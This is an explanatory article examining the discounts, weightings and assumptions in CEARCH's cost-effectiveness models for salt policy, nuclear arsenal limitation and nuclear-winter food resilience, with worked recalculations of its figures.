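# Discounts and uncertainty adjustments in Joel Tan's and CEARCH's cost-effectiveness models

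## What does CEARCH compare, and where do discounts enter its models?

The Centre for Exploratory Altruism Research (CEARCH) is a small research and grantmaking organisation that estimates how much good an extra dollar of philanthropy does in different causes, from salt policy to nuclear war. It works within effective altruism, a movement to find the most cost-effective ways of helping others. Tan, who had been a civil servant in Singapore and then a policy consultant, founded CEARCH in 2022 through Charity Entrepreneurship's incubation programme for new charities. Charity Entrepreneurship's undated profile, *Centre for Exploratory Altruism Research*, lists a seed grant of USD 100,000 and a team of two. When the profile was written, CEARCH had drawn up a longlist of 650 causes, researched about 20 of them, and picked out salt reduction, taxes on sugary drinks, and food policies against famine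 in a nuclear or volcanic winter.

It also evaluates charities for grants and advises donors. The sums are modest. Tan counted USD 150,000 in grants for salt policy and USD 63,000 for work on sugary drink taxes in a reply to a reader of his deep report on hypertension.

Tan (2022) launched CEARCH with the post *Centre for Exploratory Altruism Research (CEARCH)*, which argued that effective altruists had arrived at their main causes largely by historical accident. In the comments, he added that a thousand evaluations by one organisation with one method are more useful than a thousand by a thousand people, because results are hard to compare when the choice of method can itself make a cause look large or small.

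CEARCH compares interventions using the disability-adjusted life year (DALY), which is one year of healthy life lost. Evidence Action's *What are DALYs?* defines DALYs as the sum of the years of life lost to early death and the years lived with illness or disability. CEARCH states an intervention's marginal expected value as the expected number of DALYs averted per additional USD 100,000. It then divides that number by the DALYs that the same money would avert at a top charity of the evaluator GiveWell. An intervention at 10x averts ten times as many DALYs per dollar as a GiveWell top charity.

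Each multiple applies to a particular solution, although CEARCH's tables list causes. In October 2022, Tan estimated that lobbying for the abolition of nuclear weapons averts 248 DALYs per USD 100,000, or 0.39x. Four months later, *Shallow Report on Nuclear War (Arsenal Limitation)* (Tan, 2023) estimated that lobbying for smaller arsenals averts 3,341,695 DALYs per USD 100,000, or about 5,000x. The multiple rose because Tan chose a goal that governments have agreed to before, even though he had cut his estimate of the harm at stake in between.

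### The formula

Tan's launch post gives the marginal expected value (MEV) as

MEV = t × Σ(p × m × s × c)

The sum includes every benefit and cost of solving the problem, with costs as negative numbers. The table shows each letter's meaning, its value for nuclear war deaths in the arsenal limitation model (February 2023, shallow stage), and the adjustments applied to it.

| Letter | Meaning | Value | Adjustments acting on it |
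|---|---|---|---|
| t | Share of the problem solved per extra USD 100,000 | 0.00009 | Chance that advocacy succeeds; discounts on studies of a policy's effect |
| p | Probability that the harm occurs, per year | 0.6% | Weighting of historical frequency, expert surveys and forecasts |
| m | DALYs per person affected | 29.3 per death | Small discount for age |
| s | Number of people affected at one time | 3.22 billion deaths | Weighting of rival casualty estimates |
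| c | Persistence, in baseline-year equivalents | 52 | Reversal rate, counterfactual decline, existential risk discount, broad uncertainty discount |

Multiplying m, s and c gives about 4.9 trillion DALYs, the loss if a nuclear war were certain in every year. Applying the yearly probability of war reduces this to about 31 billion. At 0.6% a year, the expected number of wars over 52 years is roughly a third. Fewer injuries add 0.2 billion DALYs and greater economic output adds 7.4 billion. Tan expects weaker deterrence to cause slightly more conventional war, but this offsets less than 0.001% of the benefit. The total is 38.8 billion DALYs, and applying t gives the 3.3 million that USD 100,000 would avert.

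That value of t does not follow from the inputs printed beside it. CEARCH gives the campaign a 1.5% chance of success, expects success to remove 48% of the harm, and estimates the cost at USD 17.6 million. Multiplying the two percentages and dividing by 176, the number of USD 100,000 units in that cost, gives 0.00004. Without the 48%, the result is 0.000085, close to the published 0.00009, so the headline figure probably omits that factor. Including it would give about 1.6 million DALYs, or roughly 2,500x, which is half the published result but still very large.

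Effective altruists often rank causes by importance, tractability and neglectedness (how little others are doing about the problem). Tan's formula has no separate variable for neglectedness. Neglectedness instead affects c, because a problem that others are already solving would not have lasted as long, and t, because the first dollars spent on a problem usually achieve more than later ones. Tan considers it an advantage that c also covers declines that nobody is working towards, such as the fall in some diseases as countries grow richer and sanitation improves.

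CEARCH uses the same formula for very different causes, but different terms reduce the result. Hypertension is certain to occur, so p hardly matters in that model. In the deep report on hypertension (August 2023, updated August 2025), Tan lowers t by giving advocacy for salt policy a 9% chance of success and by discounting the measured effects of each policy for weak causal inference, publication bias and doubts about whether results carry over to other countries. In a catastrophe model, p is tiny and uncertain, and its estimate can matter as much as anything in t.

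Some models include an extra term. CEARCH's *Intermediate Report on Abrupt Sunlight Reduction Scenarios* covers sudden global cooling after a nuclear war or a large eruption, which would ruin harvests. It assesses a pilot study of one food source that could survive the cooling. The burden is 98 billion DALYs, and the yearly probability is 0.025%. The pilot would cost USD 23 million and cut the burden by 0.66%, with a persistence of 17 baseline years. CEARCH also multiplies by 0.87 because a catastrophe might come before the study is finished. The result is about 10,400 DALYs per USD 100,000, which CEARCH rounds to 10,000.

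### How much a life counts, and whose

CEARCH makes its ethical choices in the moral weight m. Tan sets these out in a separate document on the organisation's evaluative framework and applies them in the arsenal limitation report. CEARCH starts from a full healthy life expectancy of 63.69 years and assumes that the person saved is of median age, about halfway through, which would leave nearly 32 years. A minor discount for age, which Tan calls philosophical, and an adjustment for the population's age distribution bring the value of averting a death to 29.3 DALYs. If the halfway assumption simply halves the years, these two adjustments together remove about 8%, which is very little compared with the discounts on persistence or advocacy. A typical war injury, lasting the rest of a person's life, counts for 6 DALYs.

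CEARCH also counts income, valuing a doubling of one person's consumption for one year at 0.21 DALYs. It takes the underlying ratio from a survey that GiveWell commissioned, after correcting for respondents' tendency to give answers that sound good. The firm IDinsight surveyed about 2,000 people living in poverty in Ghana and Kenya in 2019. GiveWell combined the answers with its other work and settled on a weight of 100 for averting a death against 1 for doubling a person's consumption for a year. CEARCH's own numbers imply a ratio of about 140 to 1, so it gives income somewhat less weight than GiveWell does. The difference hardly matters for nuclear war, because economic losses make up 19% of the burden and using GiveWell's ratio would raise the total by less than a tenth.

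Tan takes a person-affecting view. He counts everyone who will exist whatever the donor does, including people not yet born, but leaves out people who would exist only because of the intervention. A totalist view would count those extra people too. Someone saved from death may have children, who have children in turn. Using expected birth and death rates and his usual discounts, Tan estimates that averting one death creates or maintains 6.4 lives. On the totalist view, arsenal limitation would therefore look about 6.4 times as good.

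Tan doubts that this changes the ranking, because the multiplier applies to every cause that saves lives. He argues that, if anything, it favours global health, because birth rates are higher now than they will be in a century, so a child saved from malaria today will probably have more descendants than a person saved from a nuclear war a hundred years from now.

The argument assumes that birth rates do not respond to population size. Tan acknowledges this, and writes that if survivors of a catastrophe did have more children, saving lives from near-extinction would be worth more than saving them in ordinary times. The opposite seems at least as plausible, because extra births after a disaster would replace some of the descendants the dead would have had, so each death averted would count for less on a totalist view.

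One commenter on the report objected to the 6.4 on other grounds, writing that it is small only because Tan applies the same yearly risk of extinction forever. Many people expect that risk to fall sharply if humanity survives the next few centuries and settles other star systems, which would raise the number of future lives at stake by many orders of magnitude. The commenter calculated that a 1% chance of settling the galaxy would mean about 10^33 expected lives. Tan answered that he had tested falling discount rates and that they barely moved his headline figure, because much of the discounting happens in the early years and a constant discount for unknown causes outweighs whatever remains. That is true inside his model, but a reader who expects a long and safe future has no reason to accept a constant discount, and for that reader the person-affecting view and the endless discount together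 remove most of what makes catastrophic risks special. In 2022, when another reader asked whether the first nuclear estimate allowed for a collapse leading to extinction, Tan said that it did not.

### Research stages and the 10x rule

CEARCH researches more promising causes in greater depth. At launch, Tan planned a shallow round of one week of desktop research, an intermediate round of two weeks with expert interviews, and a deep round of four weeks, in which CEARCH might also commission surveys or quantitative models. A cause advances to the next round only if its cost-effectiveness estimate is at least 10x.

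Tan had first hoped to do the shallow round in a day or less per cause, but building a model, checking the calculations and writing a report took longer. The extra time limits how many causes CEARCH can cover. A reader pointed out that at one week per cause, researching a thousand causes a year would need 20 researchers.

The bar is as high as 10x because early estimates tend to be too generous. Tan gave two reasons for this in November 2022. First, more research breaks a plan into more steps, each of which can fail, and this lowers the estimated chance of success. Research also finds side benefits, but these are usually small compared with the main health effect, so the estimate falls on balance. Second, other organisations had told him they had the same experience. The reports also cite the optimizer's curse, in which the option with the highest estimate tends to rank first partly because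 of errors in its favour.

In later comments, Tan gave the threshold a second purpose. He wrote that GiveWell discounts more strictly than CEARCH, and that CEARCH's figures may be up to three times too high by comparison, so a cause at 10x may really be nearer 3x. The threshold therefore also works as a rough discount applied outside the formula.

The first three causes all fell short of the bar: nuclear abolition, vaccines against fungal disease (1.7x) and lobbying for asteroid defence (2.1x). CEARCH later set aside arsenal limitation too, even though its estimate was five hundred times the bar. Tan recalled that he had worried about tractability and suspected that the estimate would fall, perhaps by a couple of orders of magnitude.

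CEARCH's estimate of what a GiveWell top charity achieves with USD 100,000 has changed over time. Dividing the DALYs in each report by the stated multiple gives roughly the estimate used. The results below come from the launch post, the reports on arsenals and sunlight reduction, Tan's *Shallow Report on Diabetes Mellitus Type 2*, a CEARCH report on low physical activity, and CEARCH's *Resilience to Nuclear & Volcanic Winter*.

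| Intervention | Date and stage | DALYs per USD 100,000 | Stated multiple | Implied benchmark |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear abolition | October 2022, shallow | 248 | 0.39x | 636 |
| Fungal vaccines | October 2022, shallow | 1,104 | 1.7x | 649 |
| Asteroid defence | October 2022, shallow | 1,352 | 2.1x | 644 |
| Sugary drinks tax | January 2023, shallow | 634,277 | 1,000x | 634 |
| Arsenal limitation | February 2023, shallow | 3,341,695 | 5,000x | 668 |
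| Resilient food pilot | By February 2024, intermediate | 10,000 | 14x | 714 |
| Physical activity campaign | January 2024, intermediate | 12,065 | 10x | 1,207 |
| Food policy for a nuclear or volcanic winter | 2024, deep | 24,000 | 30x | 800 |

The early reports agree on a benchmark of about 640 DALYs. The benchmark is harder to infer from the later reports because CEARCH rounds coarsely. For the food pilot, dividing the unrounded product of 10,400 DALYs by 14 gives about 740. A benchmark of 740 also fits the deep report, whose 24,000 DALYs would come to 32x before rounding. The physical activity campaign would come to 16x on that benchmark, so "around 10x" can be a very rough figure.

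A rise from 640 to 740 lowers every multiple by about 14%, even though the intervention hasn't changed. The difference is negligible for a cause at 5,000x, but near the threshold it can determine whether research continues. A cause that averts 7,000 DALYs per USD 100,000 would have gone on to the next round in 2022 but not in 2024.

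## How long does a policy win count, and what would have happened anyway?

A treaty or tax that reduces harm this year will usually keep reducing it next year, so Tan has to decide how many years of benefit to credit to a campaign. That number is persistence, the c in his formula. To calculate it, he counts the first year's benefit as 1, applies several annual discounts to the benefit in each later year, and adds up the results.

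Tan's arsenal limitation report of February 2023 shows how he does this for a catastrophic risk. Three months earlier, he had done the same for a common disease in *Shallow Report on Hypertension* (Tan, 2022), which assesses a campaign for taxes on sodium, the component of salt that raises blood pressure. The table compares the two reports' discounts.

| Yearly discount | Arsenal limitation (February 2023, shallow) | Sodium tax (November 2022, shallow) |
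|---|---|---|
| Reversal rate | 2% | 0.4% |
| Counterfactual decline | 0% (no trend in stockpiles) | Burden grows, then reaches zero after 2089 |
| Ageing | 0.4% | Part of the burden projection |
| Population | UN projection to 2100, then a fall of 0.76% a year | Part of the burden projection |
| Existential risk discount | 0.06% | 0.07% |
| Broad uncertainty discount | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| Pure time preference | None | None |
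| Total in baseline-year equivalents | 52 | About 44 |

### Where the rates come from

For the treaty, Tan looked at the nuclear arms control agreements that the United States and Russia had put into effect. He divided the number of years in which one side abrogated an agreement by the number in which it could have done so. This gave a reversal rate of about 2% a year, or an average life of 50 years. He doesn't estimate cheating separately, because he expects the other countries to withdraw if one reneges, and he considers the reversal rate to cover that. A count of abrogations may miss treaties that lapse at the end of a fixed term.

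Sodium taxes are so rare that Tan had almost no record from which to estimate how often governments repeal them. No country had repealed one, which would imply a reversal rate of zero, but Tan rejected that as implausible for an unpopular tax on food. He used taxes on sugary drinks instead, dividing the country-years in which a government repealed its tax by the country-years in which it could have. This gave a repeal rate of 0.4% a year, which implies an average life of 250 years. Many sugary drink taxes date only from the 2010s, so there is no record yet of how often governments repeal them after 20 years.

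The existential risk discount accounts for the chance that the people a policy would have helped are already dead. Tan sets it at a tenth of the yearly probability of nuclear war, since such a war might not kill everyone. He leaves out asteroids and supervolcanoes because he thinks both are very unlikely to happen, let alone kill everyone. The rate fell from 0.07% to 0.06% between the two reports because he re-estimated the probability of war. In November 2022 he relied heavily on superforecasters, people with an excellent record in forecasting tournaments, but by February he had decided that experts were about as reliable.

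Both reports include the same 0.1% rate for unidentified reasons why a benefit might end, such as someone else starting to fund a solution. Tan explains why this rate should be above zero, but he doesn't explain in either report why it should be 0.1% rather than 0.01% or 1%.

Ageing reduces the estimated harm in the nuclear war model but increases it in the sodium tax model. Older victims of a nuclear war each lose fewer healthy years, so Tan discounts by 0.4% a year using UN projections of median age. An older population has more high blood pressure, which adds to the burden that a sodium tax could reduce. Population growth increases the harm in both models until late in the century. In the nuclear model, fertility settles after 2100 at 1.5 children per woman, the current rate in high-income countries, and the world's population shrinks from then on.

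All these rates describe something that could happen to the policy, the problem or the people. Economists often add a further discount, the pure rate of time preference. The philosopher Toby Ord defines it as how much less a benefit counts simply because it comes later, after every adjustment for growing wealth and for the chance that the benefit never arrives. According to Ord, philosophers almost uniformly set this rate at zero. Tan's two lists leave it out, which has the same effect. Tan's August 2025 summary does not list the persistence discounts for the later, deep report on hypertension and refers readers to a separate analysis.

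### Why the totals nearly match

Tan states the 52 years for nuclear war directly. For hypertension, dividing the total health burden at stake (1.08 × 10^10 DALYs) by the first-year burden (2.43 × 10^8) gives about 44 years. The treaty's benefits therefore count for about 17% longer, which explains very little of the difference between the headline estimates of 5,000x and 300x.

A simplified calculation, which is not Tan's, shows how much each rate matters. If population stays level and a benefit shrinks by a constant fraction d each year, the total benefit over all years is 1/d times the benefit in the baseline year.

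| Nuclear discounts applied | Sum per year | Baseline-year equivalents |
|---|---|---|
| All four | 2.56% | 39 |
| Without the existential risk discount | 2.50% | 40 |
| Without broad uncertainty | 2.46% | 41 |
| Without ageing | 2.16% | 46 |
| Without reversal | 0.56% | 179 |
| Broad uncertainty alone | 0.10% | 1,000 |

The discount for reversal has the largest effect. Removing it more than quadruples the total, while removing either of the two smallest discounts adds a year or two. The published figure is 52 years rather than 39 partly because the world's population grows for most of this century. Rounding may also explain some of the gap, since a reversal rate of 1.6% would appear as 2% in the report but give 46 years before accounting for population growth.

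The same calculation for the sodium tax uses three constant rates that add up to only 0.57%. If the disease burden stayed level, the tax would be worth about 175 years, almost the same as a treaty that nobody ever abandons. It comes to 44 because Tan expects hypertension to disappear. The treaty's total is close to this mostly by luck, since its value in these models is limited by governments dropping treaties.

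Tan's projection that the burden of hypertension will fall to zero is doubtful. He regressed total DALYs between 1990 and 2019 on population, median age, and age-adjusted DALYs per person, then extended the trends. The age-adjusted rate has been falling as treatment and diets improve, and extending that decline in a straight line eventually takes it to zero, which rarely happens with real diseases. Total DALYs lost to hypertension had risen by 43.5% between 1990 and 2015, and Tan himself described the uncertainty about future growth as extremely high.

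In the intermediate report, he replaced this method with one he considered more sound and less counterintuitive. He projected the burden per person directly and multiplied it by UN population figures up to 2100. The health burden at stake rose to about 1.63 × 10^10 DALYs. If the first-year burden stayed about the same, that equals about 67 baseline years for the everyday disease, compared with 52 for the treaty. Revising one regression was enough to reverse their order on persistence, though the difference is still small compared with the gap in the headline figures.

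### Would governments have acted anyway?

Counterfactual decline is harder to estimate for weapons than for a disease. Tan looked for a trend in national nuclear stockpiles from 1945 to 2022, reasoning that past numbers already reflect the efforts of diplomats, campaigners and arms manufacturers, as well as slower changes such as democratisation. He found no significant trend in a linear regression (p = 0.88), so he set the discount to zero.

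That null result is weaker evidence than it looks, because the world's stockpile climbed until the mid-1980s and then fell steeply, and a straight line fitted to a rise and a fall can easily come out flat. Vasco Grilo, a regular commenter on CEARCH's work, objected to counting a trend only if it passes a significance test. He used forecasts from the prediction platform Metaculus, whose professional forecasters gave median estimates of 6,200 warheads in 2052 and 1,700 in 2122. From these he calculated that stockpiles between 2024 and 2100 would average 84.4% of their 2019 level. If harm is proportional to the number of warheads, as Tan assumes elsewhere in the report, the benefit falls by around a sixth. Grilo concluded that the factor was not very important, and he seems right. The likely Chinese build-up, which Tan mentions, would also tend to offset the decline.

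For health policy, a bigger worry is that the campaign only brings forward a law that would have passed anyway. A reader named Bruce raised this on the day Tan published the hypertension report. He calculated that if advocacy brings sodium taxes forward by five years, it can be credited with five years of the burden, or about 1.2 billion DALYs, which is roughly a tenth of what Tan had counted. Tan replied that the burden projection might already include the effect, since any past policy that cut sodium consumption would show up in the falling DALYs per person. He also promised to examine the question more explicitly.

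His reply covers only part of the problem, because a projection of the global burden shows how much disease will be left for a tax to prevent, but not whether the government that a charity lobbies would have passed the same tax in 2030 anyway. By the intermediate report, Tan had accepted the point and added two discounts, one for the benefit that existing sodium policies already capture and another for what he called the "mere speeding-up effect". About 5% of countries had the policies that the World Health Organization recommends, and governments were adopting them at 0.8% a year. In *Deep Report on Diabetes*, Tan (2023) estimated that existing taxes on sugary drinks already captured 20% of the possible benefit, and that any given country had a 1% chance per year of introducing such a tax.

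A 1% yearly chance that the policy would have been adopted anyway works like an extra 1% yearly discount. Assuming a burden that stays level for 51 years and then disappears reproduces the shallow sodium model's 44 baseline years. Adding the 1% discount to this approximation reduces them to about 35. So the chance that a policy win only sped up adoption removes about a fifth of the benefit on average, far less than Bruce feared.

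The average may overstate the benefit of a win, though, because campaigns are most likely to succeed where the government was already leaning their way and the tax may have been only a few years off. In Thailand, campaigners had pushed for a sodium tax since 2015, and the government planned to introduce one in 2022, but a weak economy delayed it. An extra campaign there might have brought the tax forward by a year or two. Bruce's five years could be closer to the truth for countries where advocacy succeeds, even if 1% a year is right for the world as a whole.

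### Does it matter if extinction risk falls?

David Denkenberger was the reader who objected to Tan's assumption of a constant extinction risk and put the expected future at 10^33 lives. He works at the Alliance to Feed the Earth in Disasters (ALLFED) on feeding people after global catastrophes. Tan replied that letting the risk fall over time barely changed his result.

The arithmetic supports Tan on the number of years a treaty counts. Under the simplified nuclear rates, more than 90% of the benefit comes in the first century. If the existential risk discount fell to zero after 200 years, the baseline of 39 years would increase by about two days.

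But Denkenberger was talking about descendants, and the life of the treaty is the wrong measure for them. Suppose a treaty prevents an extinction in 2060 and governments abandon it in 2080. The people alive in 2080 still exist because of the treaty, and so will the children they go on to have. The reversal rate limits how long the treaty keeps preventing wars, but not how long humanity lasts after a war is prevented.

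Once reversal and ageing drop out, the existential and broad uncertainty discounts remain. Together they come to 0.16% a year, which makes a permanent effect worth 625 years of undiscounted benefit. Falling existential risk now matters, because if the 0.06% existential discount disappears after 200 years, the total rises to roughly 900 years. The 0.1% broad uncertainty discount still caps the total at 1,000 years, however safe the future becomes. A thousand years of eight billion people is 8 × 10^12 years of life, at least twenty orders of magnitude short of Denkenberger's figure. The 0.1% discount looks negligible in a table of treaty effects, but it is enough alone to rule out astronomical stakes.

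Whether that is reasonable depends on what the 0.1% represents. If it is a real hazard that will recur every year forever, Tan's cap follows. If it stands for ignorance about the hazard, a constant rate is the wrong way to express it. Someone who thinks the true rate is equally likely to be 0.01% or 0.19% has an average rate of 0.1% but an expected duration of about 5,300 years, since the low rate alone would give 10,000. Putting more weight on very low rates makes the expected duration longer. Denkenberger's estimate works the same way, because it requires only a 1% chance that humanity reaches safety, which a single fixed rate rules out.

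Tan seems aware that this matters. In 2022 he told a reader that modelling a collapse into extinction would not change the first nuclear estimate by much, but he added that the answer might depend on one's views about "astronomical waste", meaning the loss of the vast number of people who could live in the far future.

### Artificial intelligence

AI could affect these models through the existential risk discount, but Tan left AI risk out of that discount. In February 2023 Tan wrote that precise forecasts existed for when transformative AI would arrive, but not for how much extinction risk it would bring. The hypertension report does not list AI among the risks.

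Grilo raised the subject again later, probably in mid-2025, when he was questioning Tan about other reports. He asked whether CEARCH's discounts and disease projections still made sense if AI would automate all remote work in 20 years, the researcher Ege Erdil's median forecast. He estimated that advocacy for sugary drink taxes would keep only 0.637% of its cost-effectiveness if one ignored impact after five years, and 3.88% if one ignored it after ten. Grilo did not endorse either cut-off. He expected full automation to take decades and would have counted some impact after it.

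These shares are surprisingly small, given that five of the sodium model's 44 baseline years would be 11% and ten would be 23%. This is probably because a campaign takes years to win a tax and disease rates take even longer to respond, so little of the benefit falls in the first decade. A ten-year cut-off would also exclude all the benefit of a treaty won by the arsenal campaign, because Tan budgets ten years for that campaign.

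Tan answered that CEARCH has standard discounts for global catastrophes, and that he is generally sceptical that AI will wipe out humanity or cause explosive economic growth. He granted that very fast growth might be a reason to discount programmes that raise incomes, because extra money matters less to richer people. But he thought it would make preventing diseases of affluence such as diabetes more valuable, because richer people consume more and those diseases would get worse.

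That last argument leaves out the possibility that AI also speeds up medicine. Cheap and effective new drugs would shrink the burden of diabetes and hypertension, and in Tan's framework this would count as counterfactual decline. It is hard to say which effect would be larger.

A reader who takes AI risk more seriously can add their own hazard. An extra 1% a year cuts the simplified total for the nuclear treaty from 39 years to 28, a loss of 28%. It cuts the total for the sodium tax from 44 years to 35, a loss of 21%, by the same arithmetic as a 1% chance of adopting the policy anyway. Even though this hazard is ten times the size of the broad uncertainty discount, it changes the relative standing of the two policies by only about a tenth.

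### Whose money pays for the policy?

When a campaign succeeds, the government has to spend money running the new policy. Tan discounts this cost steeply because he thinks the average government would otherwise have used the money far less effectively than a philanthropist who gives to GiveWell's top charities.

Tan builds the discount in steps. He first adjusts for the fact that an extra dollar is worth less to people in an average country than to people in a poor one, who have less to begin with. He then adjusts for the best health charities doing more good than giving cash to poor people. He also corrects for what he sees as GiveWell's undervaluing of life relative to income.

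Tan's figures imply the size of the resulting discount, which he doesn't state. Setting up the sodium tax costs a government about USD 0.93 per person, or about USD 39 million in a country of average population. Multiplying by the campaign's 13% chance of success gives an expected cost of USD 5 million. Tan enters this as USD 14,000, so in effect he counts a government dollar as about 0.3 cents of philanthropic money.

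Without the discount, the expected cost of the tax rises from USD 137,000 to about USD 5.1 million, and the estimate falls from 300x to roughly 8x. This is consistent with Tan's statement that the tax would still be around one order of magnitude better than GiveWell's top charities, but it would put the tax just under CEARCH's 10x threshold.

Discounting government costs is sound in principle, since few governments would otherwise have spent the money on malaria nets. The size of the discount is more doubtful, because it relies on the income of an average country. By October 2023, Tan was telling Grilo that CEARCH expected to fund small local charities in low- and middle-income countries, where a government dollar is worth more. He confirmed in the same discussion that he still discounted government costs. He also treated tax payments as a transfer, neither a cost nor a benefit, arguing that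 poorer people bear more of the tax but also get more of the health benefits.

This discount does not affect the estimate for arsenal limitation. Tan assigns that policy no government costs, because smaller arsenals save money on maintenance and modernisation. Counting government money at full value would therefore leave the nuclear estimate unchanged and make the sodium tax look nearly forty times less cost-effective.

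## How sceptical are the estimates of advocacy success?

Tan usually estimates a campaign's chance of success in two ways. For the outside view, he collects reference classes, or groups of similar past efforts, and works out how often they succeeded. For the inside view, he reasons about the particular governments and policy. He then takes a weighted average of the two, giving less weight to the evidence he trusts less.

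Tan often reduces the weight of evidence by orders of magnitude. His published results fit a rule in which a penalty of one magnitude leaves an estimate with a tenth of its normal weight, and a penalty of three leaves it with a thousandth. CEARCH's shallow report on hypertension combined two estimates of how much a sodium tax reduces daily consumption. A modelling study by Cobiac and colleagues (2017) gave 67 mg, and an experiment by Waterlander and colleagues (2019) gave about 393 mg after Tan's conversion. Tan penalised the experiment by three magnitudes because he doubted that people shop in real life as they do in a laboratory. The combined estimate was 67.33 mg, whereas equal weights would have given 230 mg.

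### Salt policy: 13%, then 3%, then 9%

In November 2022, CEARCH estimated the chance of winning a sodium tax from three reference classes. The first was the long Thai campaign for such a tax, which Tan gave a 50% chance of succeeding in 2023. The second was the share of governments with a salt reduction strategy that had gone on to tax sodium, and the third was Charity Entrepreneurship's data on campaigns for tobacco taxes. Each has a weakness. Thai politics may have been unusually favourable, governments with a salt strategy already have officials on the campaign's side, and tobacco is easier to tax because not everyone smokes. Tan weighted the three equally and got 12%.

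His inside view was higher, at 17%. About 42% of people polled in Ireland supported a salt tax, and Tonga already taxed unhealthy food, so he thought success was improbable but not extremely so. He trusted the outside view more and settled on 13%.

That was the chance of success after one year's work. Bruce, the reader who had asked whether governments would have acted anyway, also thought this optimistic. Tan replied that if policymakers were interested, a charity in a low- or middle-income country could probably reach cabinet ministers within a year and get a yes or no. By April 2023 he instead allowed three years and put the chance of success at 3%. In a comment he called this fairly conservative, because an organisation that spent three years in each of 33 countries could expect to win in only one.

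So the yearly chance had dropped from 13% to about 1%, close to the 0.8% a year at which governments were adopting such policies anyway. That background rate comes to 2.4% over three years. If 3% were the total chance of adoption over that period, the campaign would account for only about 0.6 percentage points of it, so the 3% makes sense only as an addition to the background rate.

The estimate later rose again, from 6% in October 2023 to 9% in the August 2025 text of the deep report. The 9% isn't directly comparable with the original 13%, because from the intermediate report onwards the campaign asks for five policies: a sodium tax, mandatory reformulation of processed food, healthier menus in places such as hospitals and schools, public education, and front-of-pack labels. Tan expects taxes to be the hardest to win, and thinks a charity might drop the tax and pursue the rest. A campaign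 for several policies should win at least one of them more often than a campaign for a tax alone would succeed.

*Advocacy for salt intake reduction* (Fairless, 2024) estimates that non-profits succeed in about 10% of attempts to get manufacturers to reformulate food, close to Tan's 9%. It counts an attempt as a success only if the government adopted the policy and implemented it properly. The two estimates are only partly independent, because Fairless wrote the report for Charity Entrepreneurship with extensive advice from Tan.

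The table multiplies each chance of success by the reduction in sodium that Tan expects if the policies pass. It assumes that successful advocacy leads to all five policies and that their effects add together, which is generous.

| Stage | Policy | Chance of success | Daily sodium cut per person if adopted | Expected cut |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shallow, November 2022 | Sodium tax | 13% | 67 mg | 9 mg |
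| Intermediate, April 2023 | Five policies | 3% | 951 mg | 29 mg |
| Deep, August 2025 text | Five policies | 9% | 414 mg | 37 mg |

On these assumptions, the expected cut grew at each stage. Tan's lower chance of success did not make the campaign look less effective at reducing sodium, because he was also asking for more.

### Discounts on the studies

In the deep report, Tan discounts the studies of each policy for endogeneity, publication bias and doubts about external validity (whether results hold in other settings). Endogeneity means that the supposed cause may depend on the outcome or on something that affects both. For example, governments may pass salt laws where people are already cutting back on salt, and researchers may then credit the laws with a fall that would have happened anyway. Publication bias arises because studies that find an effect are more likely to be published,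 so the average published effect is too large. In the intermediate report, Tan also starts from a sceptical assumption that the policies do nothing, which pulls each estimate towards zero.

Tan's summaries list these discounts without giving their sizes. Between the intermediate and deep reports, his estimates fell by 43% for a sodium tax, from 134 to 77 mg a day, and by 41% for food reformulation, from 385 to 226 mg. His estimates for labels, public education and menu changes fell by 61%, 73% and 86% respectively. Both sets of figures already include discounts, so new evidence may explain some of the difference.

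The next step, from sodium to disease, brought a much bigger reduction. In 2022, Tan relied on a study by He and colleagues (2000), in which people who ate about 823 mg less sodium a day developed 38% fewer cases of hypertension. Tan assumed the effect was proportional, so each milligram would remove about 0.046% of a country's burden. A reader, Marshall, doubted that this held for a change as small as 67 mg, because the body regulates its own blood pressure. Tan agreed that this was a major outstanding issue.

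CEARCH then commissioned a model from an epidemiologist for the deep report. According to Tan, that model and further discounts imply that cutting sodium by 100 mg removes 0.1% of the burden, or 0.001% per milligram, which is about 46 times less than he assumed in 2022. Combined with the expected cuts in the table, this lowers the estimated effect of the average campaign from 0.4% of a country's burden to about 0.04%. Most of the added scepticism about salt policy therefore concerns its effect on health rather than politics.

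### Arms limitation: 17% or 0.0000021%?

The arsenal campaign aims to persuade the United States, Russia and China to keep no more than 350 nuclear warheads each. For the outside view, Tan divided the number of years in which governments signed nuclear arms treaties by the number in which they were negotiating them. He did the same for the Chemical Weapons Convention (1981 to 1993) and the Biological Weapons Convention (1969 to 1972). He gave the nuclear treaties more weight because countries have stronger security reasons to keep nuclear weapons. This produced an outside-view estimate of 17%.

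These are success rates per year, although Tan budgets ten years for the campaign. Compounded over ten years, 17% would become about 84%, which is plainly too high for a campaign from outside government. Tan identified two reasons why the record overstates the campaign's chances. Governments tend to negotiate only when politics already favours a deal. They also began all these efforts themselves, so the record doesn't show how often an outsider can persuade a government to try.

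For the inside view, he started from a chance of at most 10% per country because advocacy is hard. He lowered this to 1% because nuclear weapons serve the strategic interests of all three powers, then adjusted for each country:

- Russia may rely more on nuclear weapons after depleting its conventional forces in Ukraine (0.1%).
- China avoids the transparency that usually comes with arms control (0.3%).
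- The United States could alarm its allies in eastern Europe by opening talks with Moscow (0.7%).

Multiplying the three gives 0.0000021%, or about 1 in 48 million.

The outside view is eight million times higher than the inside view. Tan trusted the inside view more, and giving it ten times the weight reproduces his combined figure:

(17% + 10 × 0.0000021%) / 11 ≈ 1.5%

The inside view adds practically nothing to this sum. The answer would still have been 1.5% if Tan had thought success impossible, and would have risen by only 0.002 percentage points if he had thought it a thousand times more likely. A very low estimate can pull down an arithmetic average only as far as its weight allows, so Tan's pessimism could at most divide the 17% by 11.

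Denkenberger pointed this out in a comment on Tan's report. For numbers that differ so widely, he preferred the geometric mean, which multiplies the estimates and takes a root, and so averages their orders of magnitude. With equal weights it gives 0.006%. He reckoned that favouring the inside view as Tan had done would bring the chance down to about 0.00001%, making the campaign significantly worse than GiveWell's charities. Grilo worked out the result in March 2024:

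0.17^(1/11) × 0.000000021^(10/11) ≈ 0.000000089

This is 0.0000089%, which reduces the headline estimate from about 5,000x to 0.03x. The table rescales Tan's estimate for each way of combining the two views.

| Average | Weight on inside view | Chance of success | GiveWell multiple |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | Equal | 8.5% | 30,000x |
| Arithmetic | Ten times | 1.5% | 5,000x |
| Geometric | Equal | 0.006% | 21x |
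| Geometric | Ten times | 0.0000089% | 0.03x |

Tan called the result robust because the chance of success could fall a thousandfold and still leave the campaign comfortably ahead of GiveWell. A fall that large would leave it at 5x GiveWell, below CEARCH's 10x threshold. Tan suspected the chance was up to ten times too high, which is well within that margin. But averaging his two estimates differently, with the same weights, divides the chance by about 170,000. His robustness claim therefore held only for errors much smaller than the disagreement between the two estimates.

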